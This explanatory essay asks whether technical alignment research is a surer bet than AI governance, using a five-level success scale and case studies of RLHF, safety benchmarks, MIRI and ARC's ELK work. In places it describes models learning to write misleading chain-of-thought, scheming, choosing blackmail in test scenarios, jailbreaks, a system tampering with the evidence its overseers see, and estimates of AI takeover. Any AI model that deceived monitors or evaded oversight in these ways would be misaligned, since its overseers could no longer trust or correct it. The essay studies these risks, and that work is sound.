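# Whether technical alignment is a surer bet than AI governance

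## What is being compared, and why is technical work thought to be the surer bet?

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards, voluntary commitments and advocacy through which people try to shape how companies build AI and how others use it.

Technical alignment and AI governance both deal with many problems, but the choice between them matters most to people who worry about AI systems that are more capable than humans and do not do what humans intend. Such a system might pursue a goal nobody gave it, resist correction and, at the extreme, permanently take control from people. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic,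 two leading AI companies, had signed a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction. Kaste called the underlying difficulty a "pretty straightforward logical problem": anyone who builds something smarter than people needs a way to keep it on their side.

One example of alignment research is monitoring a model's "chain of thought". Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it. But if a developer trains a model to write reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write it whatever it goes on to do, and the text stops being useful evidence. An example of AI governance is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require evaluation of the most capable models before developers deploy them. Evaluators would look for loss of control and for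 scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend), and the bill carries penalties. Both examples appear in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

Technical work and AI governance overlap. For example, a tool that lets one country check whether another is keeping an AI agreement is engineering with a political purpose. *Building technology to drive AI governance* recommends this kind of work to technical people, arguing that research inside a company does little to change the commercial pressures on that company.

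### Tractability

Arguments about where to put effort usually depend on tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of extra effort would make on a problem. Tractability differs from the chance of solving the problem, though the two are easily confused. Suppose ten more researchers could settle a dozen open questions about chains of thought within a year. The work would then be tractable, but developers might still build AI systems far more capable than people before anyone solves the main problem.

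Ben Pace (2018) writes in *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for "existential risk") that alignment is hard but intellectual progress is "very tractable". Pace means that newcomers can do useful things, such as writing clear summaries of what alignment researchers disagree about.

Extra effort also tends to achieve less as the total grows, and Pace quotes a paper on timing that makes this point about AI risk. So a field can be promising as a whole even if the next person to join it would add little.

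### The argument and its missing premise

Some people favour technical work mainly because they distrust the alternative. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Policy is slow, often blocked and easy to reverse.
2. Research results accumulate. Once somebody has found a method that works, no parliament can repeal it.
3. Therefore, extra effort to reduce the risk from AI should go to research.

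Both premises have some truth to them. CeSIA's head notes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that people have advocated for years for DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. The US government's own AI Action Plan mentions it, yet it is still not mandatory. The same essay says there has been barely any strong enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media. But it attributes the slowness to too few people pushing for policy, and argues that more people should. Slow progress alone is therefore consistent with either favoring technical work or putting more people into governance.

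The larger problem is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose policy is every bit as slow and fragile as its critics think. That makes policy a poor bet. It does not make research a better one, because nobody has yet mentioned the odds of research. Nor does accumulation fill the gap. A body of results can grow every year and still lack the one result that people need on the day they need it. To get to the conclusion, the argument needs a further premise:

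- Extra effort is more likely to succeed in alignment research than in AI governance.

"Succeed" has to mean the same thing for technical work and for governance. If a research project succeeds when researchers publish a working method, but a policy succeeds only when a legislature passes it, an agency enforces it and the next government keeps it, the definitions alone make research the surer bet.

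Technical work has less of an advantage over governance once adoption counts on both sides, because companies can fail to use a finding even though nobody can repeal it. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, depends on companies not training against their models' chains of thought. According to the CeSIA essay, Anthropic has acknowledged more than once that it did this by accident. Researchers knew what to avoid, but the company's processes let it happen anyway. The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think the problem would take some very deep insight. He now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of it, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will carry out.

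### How technical work became the default

Given how much rests on the missing premise, it is surprising how seldom anyone has argued for it.

The early AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, donors and forum writers, usually favored technical work. Pace's 2018 planning advice is close to this common attitude. It tells readers to prefer technical solutions to political or societal ones because humanity seems to have a better record of finding them. As a data point, Pace says that computer science, engineering and mathematics appear to progress faster than macroeconomics, political theory and international relations, but admits, "I don't have something strong to back this up with". There were other views in the community. Allan Dafoe (2017), speaking at a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), called for urgent research on a "grand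 strategy" for AI and expected that good global policy would take a great deal of work.

One commenter replied that Pace had compared the wrong things. People who choose policy over alignment research lobby or campaign rather than take up political theory, and progress in political theory is little evidence of how well lobbying works. The same commenter added that the advice, as stated, would apply to any problem, which cannot be right. Another brought up nuclear war, a danger that has a technical side but is fundamentally a matter of international relations, and that humanity has so far avoided. Others found that example unconvincing, because nobody would be around to count the failure if nuclear war had killed everyone, and because humanity seems to have survived the known close calls largely by luck.

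Pace made a fuller case in a public discussion with Richard Ngo, who was optimistic about policy careers. *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (Ngo, 2018) sets out both positions. Pace's argument relies on heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases dominate the average, as with wealth but not height. Pace thinks that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, that talented people should therefore look for high-variance strategies, and that AI policy is a bad place to find big wins. Ngo disagreed on every point. He argued that success is different from impact, since MySpace would have become the leading social network if Facebook had not, and that governments are "very big levers" because of their scale and their power to coerce.

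This is a real argument, though Pace acknowledged that it drew on no more than 20 to 30 hours of thought about policy as a career. It gives a reason to think technical work might do enormous good, but no reason to think it is the surer bet. High-variance strategies mostly fail, and Pace agrees that most projects end up having no useful effect while a few are crucial, which is some reason to think technical work is the longer shot.

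Four years later, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) objected to this imbalance. Grace argued that people applied "different standards of ambition" to the two kinds of work, proposing enormous efforts to overcome enormous difficulties in alignment but giving up when slowing AI down looked difficult. She collected ten reasons people offered for not trying, including that a US slowdown would let someone more reckless win the race, that regulators do not understand advanced AI, and that coordinating the whole world is too hard. Some of these are serious, but none involves comparing the odds of slowing AI with the odds of solving alignment, which is the comparison that the choice requires.

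More recent remarks about tractability are not much better supported. *Building technology to drive AI governance* describes politics as a "crowded, intractable domain full of experienced operators". CeSIA's head reports the opposite, having been told that some institution was already covered and then found almost nobody there. These accounts can both be right. Lobbying on AI in general is crowded, since senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Lobbying about loss of control is much less crowded. According to the CeSIA essay, fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend even part of their time on the UN.

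### After ChatGPT

Interest in policy grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities), up from a handful in early 2023, according to the CeSIA essay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, shifted its strategy towards public communication. In response to a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a commenter sorted the forum's AI submissions and found that about 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% were possibly relevant. By February 2026, AI safety leaders surveyed for the Summit on Existential Security named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

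Some people went further and argued that governance should come first. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (2024) ("EAs" are effective altruists), the pseudonymous sammyboiz argued that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders cannot study the most advanced models, and that a company may ignore a safeguard that slows it down. A donor reached a similar view in *Where I am donating in 2024*, judging it disturbingly likely that alignment research would not be finished when superintelligent AI arrived.

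One commenter on sammyboiz's post agreed with it because alignment had proved harder than people expected. A second disagreed, saying that alignment looked much easier than it had in 2015 because language models did what users meant, did not appear to deceive anyone and did not resist shutdown by default. (That evidence is now dated. CeSIA's head now shows policymakers an experiment on "agentic misalignment" as the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerously misaligned.) A third observed that both views favour governance. If alignment is very hard, research will not finish in time and the world needs a delay. If it is very easy, companies will manage it without much extra help, and the remaining dangers, such as misuse and war, are matters for policy.

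This argument leaves out the middle case, in which alignment is too hard to happen by default but easy enough that more research would make the difference. Extra technical work is worth most in that case, so anyone who puts a lot of probability on it can accept both halves of the argument and go on doing research.

### Modest rules or a global pause

The second commenter added that the right kind of governance depends on how hard alignment is, since hard alignment would call for ways to delay AI and easy alignment for rules against misuse. This is part of a more general difficulty with the comparison, which is that "governance" covers many different policies.

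Governance measures range from modest ones, such as compulsory testing or the responsible scaling policies in which AI companies state what they will do as their models grow more dangerous, to a global pause, an internationally agreed and verified halt or slowdown of frontier AI development. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) distinguishes a good scaling policy, which names specific conditions under which a company would have to stop, from a pause. Christiano thinks a long, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce risk significantly further if the world were united behind it, which it is not. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who take the danger seriously, who could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible or whether it would help.

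Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to quantify the difference. Greenblatt estimates about a 45% chance that misaligned AI takes over with roughly today's level of effort, pictured as perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown, Greenblatt first estimated about 7%, and later about 19%. These are one forecaster's guesses, and the revision shows how uncertain they are. Still, it is plausible that the policies that would help most are generally the hardest to get.

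Alignment research also has goals that range from modest to ambitious. Reading a model's chain of thought to catch misbehavior is modest, while making superhuman AI (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work) reliably do what people intend is ambitious. Research looks far surer than governance when that modest goal is compared with a global pause, but governance looks far surer when compulsory testing is compared with fully aligning superhuman AI. Both comparisons are unfair because they match a modest goal with an ambitious one, and much of the disagreement comes from people who have adopted one of them without saying so.

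A fair comparison depends on several questions. What counts as success for a research result and for a law? By that standard, how successful have alignment programmes been? How well do interpretability, training methods and safety checks work on current models, and would they still work on superhuman systems? How successful has governance been by the same standard? If superhuman systems are expected soon, does that hurt the prospects of research as much as those of legislation? How likely is alignment to succeed in time? Could either kind of work make matters worse, and which of them has made dangerous technologies safer in the past? The argument for technical work also leaves out whether being the surer bet is a good enough reason to choose it.

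## What counts as success in research and in policy?

Judging research and policy by the same standard requires a scale with matching steps for both, from weak success, such as a published paper or a drafted bill, to strong success. The scale below was devised for this report and is not standard in the field. From here on, "frontier developer" means a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

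| Level | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers publish a method | Someone drafts a rule |
| 2 | The method works in a controlled test | A legislature or other body enacts the rule |
| 3 | Frontier developers use it in their models | The rule is in force and an agency enforces it on frontier developers |
| 4 | It measurably lowers harmful behaviour in real use | It measurably changes what those developers do |
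| 5 | It holds for superhuman AI | It holds under competition over superhuman AI |

At each level, similar things have to go right in research and in policy, but the difficulty differs. Getting a method to pass a laboratory test is usually easier than getting a bill through a legislature, so research has an advantage at level 2. The choice between the two fields depends on whether that advantage lasts to levels 4 and 5, where the work changes how AI systems, or the companies building them, behave.

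To get from level 2 to level 3, research also needs somebody to persuade or compel a company to use the method. *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* treats this as a governance problem and gives it as a reason for people worried about AI to work on governance first.

### Two ways of tilting the comparison

People who doubt policy tend to judge it by the higher levels of the scale. The complaint that the EU's Digital Services Act is weakly enforced concerns level 3. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a polemic against lobbying to slow AI down, raises a level 4 objection, that advocates of going slower cannot name a mechanism by which slowness would produce more care or better decisions. Grace describes people who apply an even more demanding standard, treating a regulation as worthless unless it would obstruct every dangerous project. She calls this a bad mental habit,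 though she allows that her diagnosis may be unfair.

The demand for a mechanism is reasonable, since a pause in which nobody does anything useful would achieve little. The same demand applies to research, but people make it much less often there. Pace's example of tractable work, newcomers summarising disagreements, is success at level 1. A technique that catches deception in a small model in a laboratory is at level 2. How would that technique get into the products of a company whose rival is six months behind, if using it makes the model slower or more expensive? Alignment researchers may have no better answer to this than advocates of a pause have for their own proposal.

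The comparison can also be unfair to research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls alignment a solvable problem that remains unsolved because current techniques rely on human supervision, which people will not be able to provide reliably for superhuman models. That is a level 5 test, and the donor who feared that alignment research would not be finished in time applied it too. Someone who holds research to this test but celebrates the passage of a testing bill is counting level 2 as success for policy.

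In an essay on AI safety as a never-ending institutional struggle, Stephen Casper holds research to a standard that no research could meet. He argues that alignment is sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe comes from systemic effects and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. Nuclear technology, his example, reliably does what its users want and still leaves everyone in danger of war. He recommends more government capacity, more transparency and better preparation for disasters. These may all be wise, but he does not ask whether any of them would be sufficient alone. By the standard of his nuclear example, arms control has also failed, because the danger of war remains.

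One commenter answered with a comparison to biology, where inventing BSL-4, the strictest level of containment, was not a waste even though some laboratories still study dangerous viruses under weak precautions. The commenter argued that one group should invent the precautions and make them cheap, while another gets laboratories to use them. Casper agreed that such protocols are good to have, but said the complaint was about frontier companies whose focus on alignment is out of proportion to its usefulness.

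There is some reason to ask less of policy, since a policy can give researchers more time to solve the technical problem without solving it itself. But a rule that obliges companies to file reports does not create a ten-year delay, and a delay is only worth having if it holds while companies and countries compete, which is what level 5 requires of a policy.

### RLHF, level by level

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. It is probably the strongest exhibit for alignment research, so it makes a good test of the scale. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the three steps:

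1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences.
3. The first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that it scores higher.

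The reward model is used because people could not rate every answer that the third step requires. Training therefore increases predicted human approval, and approval is only a stand-in for honesty or safety.

RLHF passed level 1 through publication, and it also passed level 2. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT models were more truthful and produced less toxic text, with little loss on standard language tests, though they still made simple mistakes. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes the reduction in toxicity as small. The comparison of rater preferences also slightly favors RLHF, because the training aimed to produce answers people liked.

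RLHF stands out at Level 3. ChatGPT came out in the same year as InstructGPT, and OpenAI describes its training method as similar, though the company has not published the technical details. Other frontier developers also adopted RLHF, and few alignment ideas have gone from a paper into products on that scale.

At level 4 the evidence gets thinner. RLHF plainly makes a given model less likely to produce a toxic reply to a given prompt. Harm in real use also depends on what people ask for, how often they ask, and how bad the result is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They propose a rough correction:

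frequency of harmful replies = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Yu and colleagues applied their formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using query shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, a category that made up about 1 in 2,000 real queries. Multiplying the share it didn't refuse by the category's share of queries gives roughly one unrefused request per 100,000 queries. The model refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up almost 6% of queries, giving about 900 unrefused requests per 100,000. (Yu and colleagues report a much lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from their formula and inputs.) Refusal rates that look fairly close can therefore correspond to exposures that differ by a factor of several hundred. These figures count only the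 requests that got through and do not measure how much damage any of them did.

A second difficulty at level 4 is choosing what to compare with. A model with RLHF behaves better per reply than the same model without it. But without RLHF, the model might never have become a product that hundreds of millions of people used, so total harm could have risen while harm per reply fell.

No one has shown that RLHF reaches level 5. It may not, because it depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, and a superhuman system will give answers that they cannot judge.

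So RLHF clearly passes up to level 3, passes part of level 4, and has not yet passed any of level 5. The policy equivalent would be a rule that an agency enforces on frontier developers and that has visibly changed some of what they do, but that has never been tested by a race to superhuman AI. Few people would call that rule a failure or say it had solved the problem of governing AI.

### Credit for what would have happened anyway

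Work in research or policy can reach a level of success without deserving all the credit for it. If a company adopts a safety method, the method's inventors contributed the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without them. Economists and charity evaluators call this counterfactual impact, and both sides of the argument tend to overlook it.

RLHF is again a hard case. Any company that sells a chatbot wants a model that does what customers ask, so it had a commercial reason to develop something similar whether or not it worried about AI risk. Imitating good answers, the first of the three steps, would have fixed part of the problem without the other two. But people concerned with safety worked on RLHF for years before it had commercial value, and their rivals did not seem to be in a hurry. Most likely, safety researchers made RLHF available earlier than it would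 otherwise have been. If so, they deserve credit for the months or years gained and for what other researchers built on it in that time, but not for every well-behaved reply since.

The same discount should apply to laws. A law that obliges companies to publish safety plans they already publish reaches level 3 the day it comes into force, with perfect compliance and no effect. The discount can shrink later, because the law may hold companies to a promise they would otherwise have dropped when a competitor got ahead. A bill that never passes stays at level 1, but it may still achieve some of what level 4 requires if companies change their conduct to head it off.

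Companies most readily adopt alignment methods that improve their products, which are also the methods they had most reason to invent themselves. Legislatures most easily pass rules that industry already follows. The quickest successes in either field therefore tend to make the least difference, so simply counting successes overstates what both have achieved.

### Does a better safety score mean a safer model?

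A model can score better on a safety test because somebody made it safer, or because it is more capable and does better on nearly every test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *Safetywashing*. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues first scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most, called the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and each model's position along it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer, and used Spearman's correlation to calculate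 how closely the two rankings agreed. It is 100% when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other.

| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used to study how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
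| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias between groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

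For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. The negative correlations are more worrying, because more capable models did worse in those areas.

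Their calibration example shows how a measure meant to capture one property can reward another. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One popular measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. Lower scores are better. If one model is always 60% sure, another is always 95% sure, and both are perfectly calibrated, their calibration errors are zero but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. The second model's score makes it look far better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Across language models, better Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

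This weakens a good deal of the evidence for research at level 2, including scores for "alignment" that measure which answers people prefer. It weakens the InstructGPT result much less. Ouyang and colleagues found that a small model with RLHF beat a model more than a hundred times its size without it, which scale cannot explain. Comparing the same model before and after applying a safety method is a sound way to remove the effect of capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they observe that later researchers tend to use such controls less once a test becomes popular.

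The strongest models listed in *Safetywashing*, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are far behind today's. In August 2024, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the work in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which urged safety researchers to avoid problems that scale will solve. One commenter, shash42, replied that more capable models are also newer and may have had more safety training, so a correlation could reflect that training rather than an effect of capability. Another, nostalgebraist, asked about the slope, or how much a safety score changes as capability rises, since a strong correlation is possible even when the change is tiny. In reply, adamk largely agreed with both points and said that the correlations might not persist for more capable models or new safety techniques.

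Correlations between capability and safety seem to shift with the set of models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the difference could be due to chance. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, had almost no relation to capability in the first group and a modest positive one in the larger group. Models from different companies also differed in safety after the study adjusted for capability. This is consistent with the companies' own choices making a difference, though the study cannot show cause.

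*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, is more encouraging about research. It reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

Wang and colleagues also found a simpler fault in R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

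Better scoring also would not fix the gaps in what researchers test. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

Policy has no tests as developed as these, so its measurement problem is easier to overlook. A government can count the laws it has passed and the reports companies have filed, but both can rise while the companies train their models as before. The equivalent of controlling for capability would be to compare developers that a rule covers with similar ones it doesn't, or to check whether a change in conduct had begun before the rule. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so either comparison would be crude.

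### Best result or average result?

Someone who favours research might accept all of this and still object to the scale. They might argue that a research field should be judged by its best result, because one working method is enough and everybody can copy it. Failed experiments take some time and money and are then forgotten. On the same view, policy should be judged by the average law, because a strict law in one country is little use if the next country has none. Pace's argument from heavy-tailed distributions points in the same direction.

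The objection is right about discovery. If 50 independent projects each have a 2% chance of producing a method that would work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though each project is very likely to fail.

But a method that has been developed and not yet adopted is only at level 2. To lower the risk, every company capable of building a dangerous system has to use it, so the weakest adopter matters more than the best inventor. If there are five such companies and each has an independent 80% chance of using the method properly, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Including this second step lowers the 64% to about 21%. The figures are invented and the independence is unrealistic, but they illustrate that the second step can reduce the chance of success as much as the first.

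Most bills fail, as most research ideas do, but one good law in the right country can make up for many failed ones. Unlike a research paper, it can also bind every developer in that country at once. However, a law is harder to apply to developers abroad, and companies can decline to use a research method they find inconvenient. In both fields, the best attempt shows whether a good law or method exists, but judging whether it protects anyone requires looking at the least careful frontier developer.

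Judging either field by its best result also has a practical drawback for anyone deciding where to work, because nobody can tell beforehand which project will succeed. A newcomer to alignment research has a small chance of contributing to the next RLHF and a large chance of writing a paper that stays at level 1. A newcomer to policy faces similar odds with bills.

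## Did the programmes that set out to solve alignment reach their goals?

RLHF got as far as it did because its goal was modest, a model that does what people ask. Three other programmes aimed for level 5, a method that would work for superhuman AI. Their leaders wrote down their goals, so anyone can compare the results with them.

### MIRI's theory of reliable agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he decided this was wrong and turned the institute to alignment around 2003. From 2013 its main work was "agent foundations", an attempt to describe mathematically how a reliable reasoner and decision-maker would work. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, described it as a set of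 problems that "must be solved" before anyone could build reliably aligned smarter-than-human AI.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes a problem called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin will land, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and no real reasoner does. A programmer can read the complete code of a long program and still not know what it will print. An AI system that designed its own successor would constantly be in that position.

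MIRI researchers made real headway on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and a price of 50 cents means it gives the statement a 50% chance. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

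Suppose a reasoner prices shares that each pay $1 if a particular digit of pi is 7, and the digits are too far along for it to compute in time. If it keeps pricing the shares at 20 cents, a trader can sell one for every digit. About one digit in ten will be 7 and cost the trader $1, so the trader will gain about 10 cents a share on average, indefinitely. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must settle near 10 cents. The requirement that it can't be exploited also means that it recognises patterns among statements long before it can check them, and that its beliefs about its own current beliefs are accurate.

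This is a lasting result, and a proof is firmer than any laboratory test. But the proof concerns an idealised reasoner and does not show how to give a neural network the goals its developers intend. The algorithm is "computable" only in the sense that a program could run it given enough time. Logical induction is at level 1 on the success scale. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. Even if that is right, the programme influenced how researchers think but left the problems that "must be solved" mostly unsolved.

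In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to finding a way of building AI systems that would be easier to understand and align than those trained by gradient descent. Nearly all current models are trained this way, by adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

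MIRI kept most of this work private. That matters for the claim that research accumulates while policy is fragile. Outsiders cannot build on an unpublished failure or even learn which approaches to avoid, so for anyone outside MIRI the 2017 project did not reach level 1. (The 2016 result did accumulate, because MIRI published it.)

### MIRI puts policy first

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had changed course during 2023 because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and US senators had taken notes while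 experts gave their estimates of the chance of doom.

This is one of the few cases in which people who had spent years on alignment directly compared the odds of success for technical and policy work. MIRI had thought a technical solution more likely because the obstacles to an enforced worldwide halt were so obvious. It reversed that judgement without becoming optimistic about politics. In the announcement, it called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but ranked every other plan lower.

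Lisa, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter thought technical alignment might be solvable within ten years, because only perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they supposed light travelled through, until Einstein did without it.

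The commenter has a point that MIRI's record shows only that MIRI could not find new foundations for AI in about three years. Its pessimism about other people's approaches came from separate arguments. In 2020 its leaders said that their own disappointment had not improved their view of the alternatives, and that they remained pessimistic about most of them. Someone who never accepted MIRI's arguments against other approaches should become much less confident in MIRI's kind of research but only slightly less confident in methods like RLHF.

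### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, started from a narrower problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences, and people approve those whose predicted footage looks good.

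A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or a sequence of actions might tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have information about the swap or tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report that information.

An obvious method is to attach a "reporter" to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training perfectly. A "direct translator" answers from the predictor's internal representation of the scene, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person watching the footage would believe. They agree on every case people can judge but disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when an honest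 answer matters.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would reliably produce the translator. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. One coherent counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a proposal. They chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with no time to replace it.

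| Strategy | Why it might produce the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| One person runs the vault and tries to fool another, then labels the footage | The operator knows about tampering that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates an ideal human observer, and fails only on tampering no human could understand |
| AI assistants first teach people more about the world | People can then label subtler tampering | Gradient descent may acquire knowledge more cheaply than science does, so the predictor stays ahead |
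| People adopt the most accurate model of the world that training can find | They then know what the predictor knows | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts looks simpler than simulating a person | With a large enough predictor, translation is the more complicated job |
| Penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation | The translator can answer once the theft is settled, while the simulator needs the final footage | A thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled first |

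ARC then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022 and paid out $274,000, though most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. One prizewinner suggested penalising reporters whose answers change sharply when the world barely changes. If a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera slightly faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the screen moves too fast for the camera to catch, while the translator's hardly changes. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly alters the world it describes, so the translator's answers would jump too.

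The stated goal was significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. ARC can fairly claim the second. Nobody found a solution, and *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that ARC is no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the original report. The published strategies therefore sit at level 1. They might do better in practice than on paper, since the breaker only had to imagine a way for them to fail, and Christiano and colleagues expected some of the simplest to play a role in any practical attempt.

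### From the diamond to heuristic arguments

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC kept the vault example but now asked whether a prediction had its usual cause. Normally the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there. If it forecasts one because somebody has doctored the camera, the prediction looks the same but has a different cause. A method that recognised an unusual cause could raise an alarm without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

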